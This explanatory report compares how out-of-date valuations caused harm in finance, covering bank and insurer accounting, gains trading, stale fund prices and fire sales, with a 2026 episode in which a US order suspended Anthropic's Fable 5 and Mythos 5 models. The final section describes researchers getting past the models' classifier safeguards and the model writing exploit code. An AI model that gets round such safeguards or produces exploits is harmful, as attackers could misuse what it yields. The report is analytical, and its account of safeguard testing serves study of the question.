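Out-of-date valuations are easier to study in finance than in AI, because researchers can compare the values in a bank's books with what its assets would have sold for. A gap between the two causes harm only through what people do, or put off doing, because of the reported figure. In the earlier example, the bank's $1,000 bond is worth $846 whichever figure the bank reports. The effects on people's decisions are much harder to measure than the gap.

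### American savings and loans

Savings and loan institutions used deposits to make home loans, often at a rate fixed for 30 years. They recorded each loan at what the borrower still owed. When interest rates surged around 1980, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages kept earning the old rate.

Suppose a lender made a $100,000 loan at 6% and the going rate soon rose to 12%. The borrower pays about $600 a month, and at 12% those payments are worth only about $58,000. The lender's books would still list the loan at almost $100,000. If $95,000 of the money came from depositors, the lender would look solvent while owing far more than the loan was worth.

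Nearly a third of savings and loans failed in the 1980s and 1990s. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failures to losses on long-term fixed-rate mortgages. *The Crisis of Fair Value Accounting* (Laux and Leuz, 2009) cites the episode as a reason to expect that managers who are allowed to depart from market prices will do so to avoid reporting losses.

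The accounting didn't cause the rise in interest rates, though, and many of these lenders also lost money on risky loans. No comparable group of savings and loans reported market values, so nobody can say how many would have survived with more accurate books. The case shows how large a hidden loss can become, but it is weak evidence about how much damage hiding losses did.

### Loan losses in the 2008 crisis

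Banks also record most of their loans at historical cost, less an allowance for losses. Before 2008, the rules required them to wait for evidence that a loss had already occurred before booking it, and many critics blamed this for write-downs that were too small and too late.

Jannis Bischof, Christian Laux and Christian Leuz summarise their research in a 2022 SAFE Finance Blog post, *What the financial crisis teaches us about bank disclosure and loss recognition*. They agree that the write-downs came late and were much too small at first. But they didn't find that the rule had held banks back, and they considered managers' reluctance to admit losses and weak enforcement more likely explanations. If that is right, a better rule may not help much. Banks must now forecast their loan losses, which gives reluctant managers even more discretion.

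Bischof, Laux and Leuz also found that when banks first disclosed their exposure to risky mortgages, share prices and the cost of insuring against a bank's default showed no strong adverse reaction. The disclosures were vague, however, and banks kept revising their losses upwards, which probably did more harm by eroding trust.

They also compared countries. Some regulators use "prudential filters", which stop certain losses from counting against the capital that a bank must hold as a cushion. In countries with these filters, banks that suffered losses were less likely to respond by cutting dividends, raising money or selling deteriorating assets. Countries differ in many other ways, so the filters may not explain all of this.

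Huizinga and Laeven (2009), in *Accounting Discretion of Banks During a Financial Crisis*, used share prices to estimate how far American banks had overstated troubled assets. Suppose two banks are identical except that one holds mortgage securities recorded at $10 billion and the other holds $10 billion in cash. If the first bank's shares are worth $2 billion less in total, investors are valuing the securities at about 20% below the recorded figure. Huizinga and Laeven found that investors discounted real estate loans and mortgage securities far more than the banks' books did, especially after the mortgage crisis began. The published version, *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*, adds that the overvaluation was worse at bigger banks.

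Frightened investors can undervalue an asset, so panic may account for some of the discount. Share prices also reflect the chance of a government rescue, which Huizinga and Laeven think is why the discounts were smaller at distressed banks. Panic less easily explains their findings that banks with large holdings of mortgage securities set aside less for bad loans, and that distressed banks in particular classified those securities in ways that inflated their recorded value.

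### Silicon Valley Bank and the failures of 2023

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.08% to 4.57%. Jiang and colleagues studied how this affected the value of American banks' assets. They sorted each bank's reported loans and bonds by maturity, then applied the price falls of traded funds and indexes with similar contents. They estimated that the banks' assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than their books showed, a drop of about 10% for the average bank. The losses equaled 96% of the total capital banks held before rates rose.

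The total depends on the method. Other researchers got $1.75 trillion and $1.1 trillion, and a more cautious version of Jiang and colleagues' calculation gives well over $1 trillion. All of these estimates show a very large gap.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors withdrew huge sums within two days. About 500 banks had worse losses, but only 1% of banks relied more heavily on deposits above the government insurance limit, which funded 78% of SVB's assets.

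Jiang and colleagues use a model to explain why this matters. In a simple illustration of it, a bank's assets have fallen from $100 to $88, and it owes depositors $90. It pays them less than the market rate, and keeping this cheap funding is worth $6 to the bank. If the depositors stay, the bank is worth $4. If they leave, the $6 disappears and the bank is $2 short. It therefore makes sense for depositors to leave if they expect a run and to stay if they don't.

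Another version of *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* estimates that if half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn their money, almost 190 banks might have been unable to repay insured depositors. Only a few banks had failed by early 2024, though the government had intervened by then, and the model can't predict which vulnerable banks will suffer a run. So unrecorded losses made runs possible, but most banks that had them survived.

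More up-to-date books might have saved SVB by forcing it to act while the problem was smaller. Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, report that SVB's unrecorded losses on the bonds it kept at cost were $10 billion in mid-2022 and $16 billion by the end of September, as much as its entire core capital. But recording the losses might also have started the run earlier.

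The losses were also public, because banks have to disclose the market value of such bonds in the notes to their accounts. *Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2025) cites research showing that bank share prices were insensitive to these losses until March 2023, so disclosing up-to-date values in the notes evidently put little pressure on banks.

### Reclassifying bonds to avoid revaluation

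American banks put most of their bonds into one of two accounting categories. They record "available-for-sale" bonds at market value and "held-to-maturity" bonds at cost. To classify a bond as held-to-maturity, a bank must intend to keep it until the borrower repays and be able to do so.

Granja and colleagues found that banks moved almost $1 trillion of bonds from available-for-sale to held-to-maturity during 2021 and 2022. The total value of the banks' bonds stayed at around $6 trillion, but the share recorded at cost rose from about a third to 45%. The researchers estimated that reclassification had kept $175 billion of losses out of the banks' books by the end of 2022, though they had to assume that the reclassified bonds resembled the rest of each bank's holdings. For more than a tenth of the banks that reclassified bonds, the avoided losses exceeded half of their capital.

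A bank with steady funding could have reclassified its bonds in good faith. Granja and colleagues compared banks by how much they depended on uninsured deposits, which depositors can withdraw at any time. Only 1% of banks that got less than a fifth of their funding from these deposits reclassified bonds, compared with more than 10% of banks that got over half. Banks with less capital were also more likely to reclassify. Many of the banks that reclassified were therefore among the least likely to be able to hold a bond for its full term, as the category requires.

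Some kinds of oversight seem to have limited reclassification. Fragile banks under a national regulator reclassified less often than fragile banks that a state agency also supervised, but banks with a Big Four auditor were no less likely to reclassify than others. Granja and colleagues warn that banks partly choose their regulators and auditors, so a more scrupulous bank may prefer a stricter regulator.

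SVB also took more risk as its losses grew. At the end of 2021 it had hedged about 12% of its bonds against rising interest rates, and a year later only 0.4%. Its shareholders would have profited if rates had fallen, but rates rose, and most of the loss fell on others, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Economists call this kind of risk-taking "gambling for resurrection". The accounting may not be to blame for it, since Granja and colleagues found no relationship across banks between the share of bonds recorded at cost and the amount of hedging.

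### Selling winners and keeping losers

Under historical cost accounting, an owner records a gain or loss on an asset when they sell it. An owner who needs to report more capital can therefore sell assets that have risen in value and keep those that have fallen, a practice called gains trading.

Suppose an insurer owns a mortgage bond and a government bond that each cost $100, and owes its customers $150. Its recorded capital is $50, and the regulator requires $45. The mortgage bond then falls to $70 and the government bond rises to $110. A rating agency downgrades the mortgage bond, so the regulator now requires $55 of capital for as long as the insurer owns that bond. The insurer's recorded capital is still $50, so it is $5 short.

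| Choice | Recorded capital | Required capital | Capital at market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both bonds | $50 | $55 | $30 |
| Sell the mortgage bond | $20 | $45 | $30 |
| Sell the government bond | $60 | $55 | $30 |

Only selling the government bond satisfies the regulator, although the sale makes the insurer no richer and leaves it holding the riskier asset. The sale also makes its books less accurate. They used to overstate its capital by $20, because the unrecorded gain on the bond offset part of the unrecorded loss. Once the sale records that gain, they overstate it by $30.

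If the insurer had to record the mortgage bond at its market value, the $30 loss would already be in the books. Selling the bond would then add no further loss and would reduce the required capital by $10.

*Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,882 American insurers between 2004 and 2010. During the financial crisis, rating agencies downgraded thousands of mortgage-backed and similar securities. Life insurers could mostly keep recording these at historical cost, but property insurers had to use market value if it was lower. When a security fell from the top rating to a speculative one, life insurers kept 79% of their positions at cost and sold 12%, while property insurers kept 45% at cost and sold 20%.

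The insurers that the downgrades hurt most did the most gains trading. Ellul and colleagues compared government and corporate bonds that had large unrecorded gains with those that had small ones. At badly affected life insurers, a large gain raised the chance of a sale in any quarter by 1.1 percentage points more than it did at other life insurers, a substantial difference given the average chance of 3.7%. Property insurers did less gains trading than life insurers with similar exposure to the downgrades.

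Life and property insurers are different businesses, which could account for some of this, so Ellul and colleagues also compared life insurers with one another. In some states, such as New York, the insurance commissioner could insist on market values, while others, such as Illinois, left more of the decision to the insurer. Life insurers based in the stricter states were about a third more likely than average to sell a downgraded security, and they did less gains trading. This is better evidence that the accounting rule changed behaviour, because the companies are in the same business and rarely move to another state. The comparison depends on how Ellul and colleagues classified each state's law, but the results held when they reclassified the doubtful ones.

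Gains trading affected other investors too. Corporate bonds on which life insurers had large unrecorded gains did worse during the crisis than similar bonds, presumably because insurers were selling them. Historical cost accounting is supposed to prevent such selling pressure, but here it moved the pressure from the bad assets to the good ones.

Fuster and colleagues found much the same pattern among large American banks in 2022 and 2023. In a typical quarter, banks sold about 9% of the bonds worth at least their book value and about 1% of those worth less. The gap remained among banks that held the same bond in the same quarter but had recorded it at different values, so the bond's quality can't explain it.

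These bonds were all classified as available for sale, so the balance sheet already showed their market value. But a loss on them reduces a bank's profits only when it sells, and most banks can also leave the loss out of their regulatory capital until then. Banks that could leave losses out were 7.9 times as likely to sell a bond that wasn't trading at a loss as one that was, compared with 3.1 times for banks that couldn't. This suggests that updating a figure has less effect if nothing depends on it, though Fuster and colleagues point out that banks aren't randomly assigned to these rules.

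### Trading against stale fund prices

Outsiders can sometimes profit directly from an old valuation. An American mutual fund sets a price for its shares at the end of each trading day, and investors buy and sell at that price. If the fund owns Japanese shares, the latest Tokyo prices for them are about 14 hours old by then. When American shares have risen sharply during the day, Japanese shares will probably rise the next morning, but the fund's price doesn't yet reflect this.

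Suppose a fund has a million shares priced at $100, but the day's news means its holdings are really worth $102 million. A trader puts in $10 million and gets 100,000 shares. The next day, prices in Tokyo rise to reflect the news, and the fund holds $112 million for 1.1 million shares, or about $101.82 each. The trader has made roughly $182,000 overnight at the expense of the long-term investors, whose shares would otherwise be worth $102. *Stale Prices and Strategies for Trading Mutual Funds* describes this transfer and illustrates the strategy with three Vanguard funds.

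Zitzewitz (2003) calculated in *Who Cares About Shareholders?* that investors could earn 35% to 70% a year by trading international funds in this way. The cost to the funds' long-term investors rose from 0.56% of their holdings in 1998–99 to 1.14% in 2001. The same kind of stale price became more expensive, evidently because traders were learning about the opportunity.

Funds could have fixed this by updating their prices for the day's news, but the vast majority didn't, even under pressure from the regulator. According to the abstract of *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, funds that charged higher fees and had more insiders on their boards did less to protect their investors and acted more slowly. That is a correlation, but it fits the idea that managers neglect a problem when somebody else pays for it.

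Bond funds have a similar problem because many bonds go days or weeks without a trade. Choi, Kronlund and Oh (2022) found in *Sitting bucks* that stale prices were still widespread in these funds and worst during crises. Traders took their money out of overvalued funds, which increased the risk of a run. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, replies that the cost to remaining investors is typically very small, even in periods such as March 2020. ICI has an interest in avoiding new rules, but its claim is about the average fund and could be true even if Choi and colleagues are right about the worst cases. Stale prices may occasionally help, as UCLA Anderson Review reports a finding that they can slow withdrawals from bond funds when interest rates rise steeply.

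### The defence of historical cost

An auditor can check an asset's purchase price against an invoice. But if the asset rarely trades, its market value has to come from a model, and two honest accountants may estimate it differently. Laux and Leuz describe this as a trade-off between relevance and reliability that accountants have debated for decades.

The reclassified bonds show a limit to this advantage. The cost of each bond was easy to verify, but the bank could keep using that cost only if it was able to hold the bond to maturity, which was a matter of judgment.

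Defenders also argue that a fall in price may be temporary, and an owner who doesn't need to sell can wait for the price to recover. The strength of this argument depends on why the price fell. In a panic, buyers may disappear and a sound bond may sell for much less than its future payments are worth. Somebody who holds it to maturity then loses nothing, and recording the panic price could force sales that push prices down further.

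A fall caused by higher interest rates is different. The $1,000 bond still repays in full, but it earns $20 a year less than a new one. Over ten years that shortfall is worth $154 today, and historical cost leaves this loss out. Unless rates come down again, waiting only spreads the loss over ten years. A bank that has to pay its depositors $40 a year while the bond brings in $30 will be losing $10 a year well before the bond matures.

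A better argument for letting banks hold bonds at cost is that marking down the bonds alone can make a sound bank look weak. When interest rates rise, a bank's bonds lose value, but its cheap deposits become more valuable, and the accounts don't record that gain. In Granja and colleagues' model, a sound bank may then raise costly capital that it doesn't need. Holding the bonds at cost prevents this, but it also lets a weak bank pass for a sound one.

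Laux and Leuz accept that market prices can mislead, but they point out that historical cost doesn't measure what an asset is worth either. They suggest that a company could report the market price and add its own estimate of what the asset will pay if held to maturity. Readers could then judge whether the company will be able to hold it that long.

Accounting rules discourage banks from breaking their promise to hold bonds to maturity. A bank that sells held-to-maturity bonds early, or moves them back to the other category, typically loses the right to use the held-to-maturity category. The FDIC (2024) upheld a finding against a bank that had moved $261.6 million of bonds back to the other category in March 2022, just as interest rates began to rise. But the rule binds only the bank, so SVB's depositors were free to withdraw their money even though SVB had promised to hold $98 billion of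 its bonds to maturity.

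## Whether frequent revaluation caused overreaction in finance

Historical cost let lenders carry losses for years without recording them. Critics of fair value had the opposite fear, and argued loudly in 2008 that if a bank has to record every fall in price, it will sell in a hurry and push prices down further. According to CFA Institute (2012), a professional body for investment analysts, they complained that banks wrote assets down too far, that the write-downs used up the capital regulators required, and that the shortage of capital led to procyclical forced sales.

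### How a small loss could lead to a large sale

Suppose a bank owns assets worth $100 and owes $90, so its equity (what is left for the owners) is $10. A regulator limits its leverage to 10, meaning its assets can't exceed ten times its equity. The bank is at the limit. Prices then fall by 2%, so the assets are worth $98 and the equity is $8. The bank may now own only $80 of assets, so it must sell $18 worth and use the money to repay debt.

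A $2 loss has led to an $18 sale. The bank could instead raise $1.80 from new shareholders, which would bring its equity to $9.80 and let it keep all $98 of assets. But few people want to buy bank shares during a crisis.

One bank selling $18 of assets may not move the price. If many banks are at the same limit and own the same kind of asset, their sales push the price down again. If that costs the bank another 1%, or $0.80 on the $80 it has left, its equity drops to $7.20 and it has to sell a further $7.20 of assets. If the loss from each later sale is in the same proportion to its size, the rounds get smaller, and the bank ends up with about $67 of assets. If the first round of selling had cost $2 instead of $0.80, each round would be as large as the last, and four of them would use up all the bank's equity. The danger therefore depends mostly on how far the sales move the price.

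Under historical cost, the books show $100 of assets and $10 of equity, and the rule doesn't force a sale. But the bank's true leverage has risen to 12.25 ($98 divided by $8). A further fall of just over 8% would wipe out its equity, whereas the bank that sold down to $80 could survive a fall of almost 10%. Whether the bank was right to wait depends, as with any unrecorded loss, on why the price fell.

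### Two models of forced selling

Plantin, Sapra and Shin (2008), in *Marking‐to‐Market*, model managers who care about what the next accounts will show and who own loans with few buyers. As an invented example, suppose a loan will pay $100 if the bank keeps it but would sell for $95 today. If nobody else sells, the manager gains nothing by selling. If all the other managers sell, the price falls from $95 to $81. A manager who sells along with them gets $88 on average, while one who keeps the loan has to record it at $81. A manager who expects the others to sell will therefore sell too, and all of them give up a loan worth $100 for about $88.

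Historical cost causes a different mistake in this model. A manager whose loan has risen in value sells it for less than it is worth, which resembles the life insurers' gains trading. Which rule does more harm depends on the asset. Marking to market does the most harm when assets are long-lived, hard to sell, and senior (paid before other creditors), as most bank loans are. A senior loan can never pay more than the borrower owes, so historical cost hides few gains. Marking to market does better for short-lived assets that trade in busy markets.

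Allen and Carletti's *Mark-to-Market Accounting and Liquidity Pricing* describes how losses at insurance companies can cause a solvent bank to fail when buyers are short of cash. The insurers have to sell long-term assets that banks also own. Suppose they must sell 100 bonds that will each pay $100 in a few years, and the only available buyers have $8,000 between them. The price can't be more than $80, however safe the bonds are. A bank that owns another 100 of these bonds, and owes $9,000 when they mature, now looks $1,000 short at market prices. If a regulator closes it for that reason, it fails even though it could have paid everyone. Under historical cost accounting, it stays open and pays its debts.

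That conclusion reverses if the bonds will not pay $100. Historical-cost accounting then lets an insolvent bank stay open, and its losses may grow. *Marking to Market for Financial Institutions*, by Allen, Carletti and Poschmann, gives the usual argument for market values, which is that they help regulators and investors judge how risky a bank is.

These models show that a spiral is possible, but not how often one happens. They also assume that banks record assets at current market prices. The SAFE Finance Blog post on bank disclosure points out that real rules often let banks use their own estimates instead, and that it isn't obvious a spiral would still occur if they did.

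### American banks in 2008

Laux and Leuz (2009), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, examined how falling market prices could have reduced banks' capital and found that most of the ways this could happen were limited. Loans made up about half of a typical bank's assets or more, and banks recorded nearly all of them at cost. Large American banking groups held about 36% of their assets at or near fair value, but much of this was available-for-sale bonds, on which ordinary losses didn't reduce regulatory capital until the bank sold them. Trading assets, about 12% of the total, were the only ones on which every loss reduced capital immediately. At the 31 banking groups that failed between January 2007 and July 2009, loans were roughly three quarters of the balance sheet and trading assets played almost no part.

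Banks also had some choice about what counted as fair value. Under the rules, they could not use prices from forced sales, and they could use models when a market had stopped working. In early 2007 the banking groups valued 34% of their fair-value assets at quoted market prices, and two years later 19%. Citigroup moved $53 billion of assets into the category with the most room for judgment between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008. At the end of 2008 it had $19 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds outside its trading portfolio, and had treated only $2.8 billion as more than temporary.

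If fair value accounting had pushed recorded values too low, banks should have been able to sell assets for more than their books showed. But in its best-known sale, Merrill Lynch sold $30.6 billion of mortgage-backed investments for 22 cents on the dollar, after recording them at 65% more than that price. Share prices also suggest that recorded values weren't too low. Investors valued a dollar of assets that banks had priced using their own assumptions at 20 to 30% less than a dollar of assets with a quoted price.

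Fear of forced sales could explain that discount, since investors would pay less for a bank they expected to sell assets in a panic. But bank shares kept falling relative to the banks' recorded values into early 2009, even after the government's rescue in October 2008 had made such sales less likely. Laux and Leuz call this evidence only suggestive. Their comparison of loan losses is stronger because it doesn't use market prices. For each of the four largest banking groups, even the lowest outside forecast of loan losses was at least 45% above what the bank's own figures implied.

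It is harder to say whether market prices were too low. In April 2008, the Bank of England estimated that an index of securities backed by home loans overstated the likely losses by more than 20%. But in October 2009, when the worst was over, the index was well below its April 2008 level, so the earlier prices may have been a fairly good forecast rather than a result of panic.

Laux and Leuz concluded that fair-value accounting was unlikely to have made the financial crisis much worse, with a few possible exceptions among banks with large trading portfolios. Citigroup, for example, lost more than $26 billion on trading in 2008, equal to 19% of its regulatory capital at the start of the year. Laux and Leuz also warned that fair value may have done little harm because banks used it so little. Their evidence therefore doesn't show that banks could safely mark everything to market.

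Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, reached a similar view about bank failures. In October 2008, Congress gave the commission 90 days to study fair value and, according to the magazine CFO, the power to suspend the rule. The staff reported on December 30 that fair value "did not appear to play a meaningful role" in that year's bank failures. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) notes that the report advised keeping the rule but made eight recommendations, including better guidance for markets with little trading. The finding does not rule out overreaction, because forced sales could depress prices and lending without making any bank fail.

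Brad Badertscher, Jeffrey Burks and Peter Easton studied American commercial banks in *A Convenient Scapegoat* (2012). They found that fair-value losses reduced the banks' regulatory capital very little, and that the banks did not sell more securities during the crisis than before it. Badertscher told Mendoza College of Business, where all three worked, that critics were "blaming the messenger" for bad loans.

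Later researchers describe the result on sales in different ways. *Tainted portfolios*, an article on accounting rules for securities, says the study found no evidence of procyclical sales. Others point out that banks that recorded write-downs tended to sell more mortgage securities. The write-downs may not have caused those sales, since a bank that loses faith in a bond has reason both to write it down and to sell it. In any case, the sales were too small to have driven the market.

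### Insurers that sold at a discount

The best evidence for forced sales comes from insurance companies. In *Did Capital Requirements and Fair Value Accounting Spark Fire Sales*, Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2012) studied 5,014 trades that insurers made between 2006 and 2009 in mortgage-backed securities that had also traded before. Following the same security from one trade to the next helped them tell whether its price was low because the insurer was forced to sell or because the security itself was poor. They also had data on the individual mortgages behind each security.

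The insurer in the earlier example could benefit from such a sale. Once it has recorded its mortgage bond at $70, selling the bond reduces the capital it needs by $10, so it would be better off selling at any price above $60. Under historical cost, it would rather keep the bond. The cheap sale therefore depends on both the accounting rule and the capital rule.

Simply comparing weak and strong insurers wouldn't prove this, since bad mortgage bonds might be what made an insurer weak. Merrill and colleagues therefore looked for insurers that were short of money for another reason. They used operating cash flow, which mostly reflects whether an insurer collects more in premiums than it pays in claims. A run of expensive claims is unrelated to the quality of an insurer's mortgage bonds.

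Property insurers were again more likely to sell than life insurers. Among property insurers, those with less capital were more likely to sell. Among life insurers, capital made no clear difference before 2009, when their accounting rules moved closer to those for property insurers. Property insurers with negative cash flow also got worse prices. A one-standard-deviation worsening of their cash flow went with a sale price 8 to 12% lower. The discounts were largest on the bonds whose credit quality had fallen most, which insurers must hold the most capital against.

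A 2013 version of the paper by Merrill and colleagues adds that the usual buyers pulled back during the crisis and that prices recovered afterward, both of which a panic would produce. The final version, *Were there Fire Sales in the RMBS Market?* (2021), concludes that the market as a whole behaved as it would in a fire sale, when holders sell under pressure at prices below what the assets are worth. These findings are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but they don't establish how much of the crash in mortgage securities came from insurers' accounting, because hedge funds and others were also selling or unable to buy.

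### The easing of the rules in April 2009

By early 2009, banks were finding it hard to keep calling their losses temporary. That April, under pressure from Congress and the banks, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, made it easier for banks to use their own models in place of market prices. It also relaxed the treatment of lasting losses on bonds. Suppose a bond cost $100, now sells for $70, and will probably pay $8 less than promised. Before the change, a bank that admitted the loss was lasting had to deduct $30 from its profits. Afterwards it deducted only $8, as long as it did not plan to sell the bond and was unlikely to have to.

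Bhat, Frankel and Martin (2011), in *Panacea, Pandora's Box, or Placebo*, used the weakening of the mark-to-market rule to test whether the rule made banks sell as prices fell. If it did, banks' holdings of mortgage securities should have moved in the same direction as prices, and should have done so less after the rule was weakened. They found both patterns among banks that had a lot of these securities, many bad loans and little capital, which are also the banks that a spiral of selling and falling prices should affect most.

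The timing makes this finding hard to interpret. Markets began to recover in spring 2009, and the government was testing the largest banks and supporting them with public money. Any of these could have stopped weak banks from selling. The finding is still some evidence, since the effect appeared in the banks where the theory predicts it, but it would be more convincing if the rule had changed in a calmer year.

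Khan (2010), in *Does Fair Value Accounting Contribute to Systemic Risk in the Banking Industry?*, found that trouble spread more from bank to bank when banks reported more at fair value, especially when markets were illiquid. Laux and Leuz objected to an earlier version. Banks' use of fair value had been growing for years, along with other things that spread trouble, such as borrowing against collateral. Khan also measured the spread using bank share prices, which can fall together even if nobody sells a mortgage bond cheaply.

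Accounting Today's *Fair Value Accounting's Role in Financial Crisis Scrutinized* reports on a study that found that fair value accounting was unfairly blamed for the crisis, but that some investors reacted positively to news of looser rules. These investors may have expected fewer forced sales, or they may equally have expected regulators to leave weak banks alone, which is good for shareholders even when it is bad for the deposit insurer.

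### The valuation and the rule that acts on it

In the example of the bank with $100 of assets, the new valuation only revealed a $2 loss, and it was the leverage limit that forced the $18 sale. Changing the limit, or what counts towards it, could therefore prevent the sale without changing the valuation.

The same spiral can happen without any accounts. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $90 against securities worth $100, and its lender insists on a cushion of 10%. When the securities fall to $98, the fund has to sell $18 of them, as the bank did. If the lender gets nervous and raises the cushion to 20%, the fund has to sell $58 worth instead. Lenders make these demands whenever the market price moves, regardless of the value in the fund's accounts. In June 2007, two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns had trouble meeting such demands, and within about a month both had lost nearly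 all their value.

Laux and Leuz accept that spirals of this kind probably occurred, but argue that people confuse them with the effects of accounting. Investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers depended on short-term loans, so their lenders would have worried about mortgage losses whatever the books showed. This argument only partly defends frequent revaluation, because the revaluations under these loan contracts were the fastest in the financial system and did lead to forced sales. The contracts required immediate payment after each revaluation.

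Later research mostly fits this division between the valuation and the rule. *Tainted portfolios* cites work by Amir Amel-Zadeh, Mary Barth and Wayne Landsman, who found that capital requirements, rather than fair values, made banks borrow more in good times and less in bad ones. According to the SAFE Finance Blog post, Christian Laux and Thomas Rauter found no evidence that unrecorded gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds had this effect. Biqin Xie found that banks as a group have losses on these bonds during economic expansions, presumably because interest rates rise then. If banks do have such losses, marking the bonds to market would restrain them in a boom.

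The division also helps to explain why banks and insurers behaved differently. A property insurer had to record the fall in a mortgage bond's value and then needed more capital to keep the bond. Most banks could avoid at least part of this because they could value the bond with a model or call the loss temporary, or because the regulator ignored the loss. Some evidence suggests that commercial banks bought mortgage securities during the crisis rather than selling them. This explanation is an inference from separate studies, though, and no experiment has put the same firms under both sets of rules. Acharya and Ryan (2016) reviewed research on bank reporting and stability and identified study-design problems that researchers still have to solve before such results are easy to interpret.

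### What regulatory filters prevent and what they cost

Prudential filters, which keep some losses out of regulatory capital, make a new valuation less likely to force a sale. If the $100 of assets in the example are available-for-sale bonds, the accounts show equity of $8 after the price falls, but the regulator adds the $2 loss back and counts $10. The bank is still within its limit and doesn't have to sell its bonds, and investors can still see the loss in its accounts.

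The filter also removes a reason to replace the lost capital. If the bank earns $1 a year, it could rebuild the lost $2 in two years by paying no dividends. With the filter it can go on paying them, and its true leverage stays above 12. The earlier finding that banks with filters did less in response to losses comes from *Accounting for Financial Stability* (Bischof, Laux and Leuz, 2020). The study compared banks over time and within countries as well as across them, which makes the result more persuasive, although the regulators who chose filters may also have been more lenient in other ways.

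International banking rules agreed after the crisis, known as Basel III, abolished the filter for available-for-sale bonds. American banks objected, and the United States let all but the largest choose once, irrevocably, whether to keep it. Chircop and Novotny-Farkas (2016) explain that removing the filter could lead regulators to step in needlessly when prices fall temporarily, while keeping it gives managers less to lose from taking too much risk.

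Cole, Silverstein and colleagues (2025) report that after interest rates rose in 2022, American banks ended the year with $620 billion of unrealized losses on their securities. Yet their core regulatory capital was about 13.6% of their risk-weighted assets, and officials called the system well capitalized. *Partial Effects of Fed Tightening*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, explains that this capital figure left out much of the loss. Few banks had protected themselves against the rise in rates. An earlier version of the paper by Granja and colleagues found that banks had used derivatives to hedge the interest rate risk on only 6% of the industry's assets.

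A filter was also less useful in 2022 than it would have been in 2008. In the model by Plantin and colleagues, marking to market does the most harm when assets are hard to sell. Many of the bonds in 2022 were issued or backed by governments, and such bonds usually have plenty of buyers. The filter was therefore protecting banks from a fairly unlikely spiral, and as a result many of them put off dealing with a real loss.

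Laux and Leuz suggest that in a crisis regulators should adjust the capital requirement instead of the accounting. A regulator could, for instance, give the bank in the example two years to get back to a leverage of 10, provided it pays no dividends until then. The bank would avoid a hurried sale but would still have to act on the loss. But if regulators loosen the rules in every crisis, banks will come to expect it and take more risk beforehand.

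## What happened when AI risk assessments were revised in 2026

Only a few public cases exist in which somebody revised an AI risk assessment and acted on it. The best documented ones date from June to October 2026. In June, Anthropic switched off two new models after an order from the US government. In August and September, OpenAI raised its estimate of how well its unreleased Astra model could hack and paused training twice.

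### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went on general sale. Fortune (2026) reported that classifiers would block Fable 5's answers in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would usually answer instead.

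Fable 5's safety case therefore relied on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking them before release. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually, and it assumed there would be narrower jailbreaks. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a small breach would probably expose only harmless answers.

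The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

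The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that the order gave no specific reasons and that the government had offered it only verbal evidence. In a statement that day, Anthropic described the flaws it had seen as minor and already known. It didn't mention the exploit code, which it disclosed on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

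By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If those tests were fair, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic doesn't say what new evidence this decision was based on. Restricting access to known American organisations addressed the order's stated concern, foreign access, without changing the model. The government lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the return to permission from the Commerce Department.

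The second decision had more evidence behind it. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong".

### Correction, overreaction or politics

The suspension was a prompt correction if the government had good reason to fear that the bypass could be extended. Behind its safeguards, Fable 5 had the same hacking ability as Mythos 5, and officials might have acted too late if they had waited for a full investigation. The episode also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, but it could have done so while Fable 5 stayed on sale, so that repair alone doesn't justify the shutdown.

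Anthropic considered the order an overreaction and argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied as a general standard. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog, "Well this is nuts" (Willison, 2026). The best evidence for this view is that much weaker models could do the same things. CAISI's reported opinion also supports this view because it covered both the old and new safeguards. However, both pieces of evidence come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its product.

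The order also fitted the problem badly, because a rule against foreign access would have left Americans free to use the bypass. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. This suggests either that officials were worried about the underlying model or that they used the legal power available to them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

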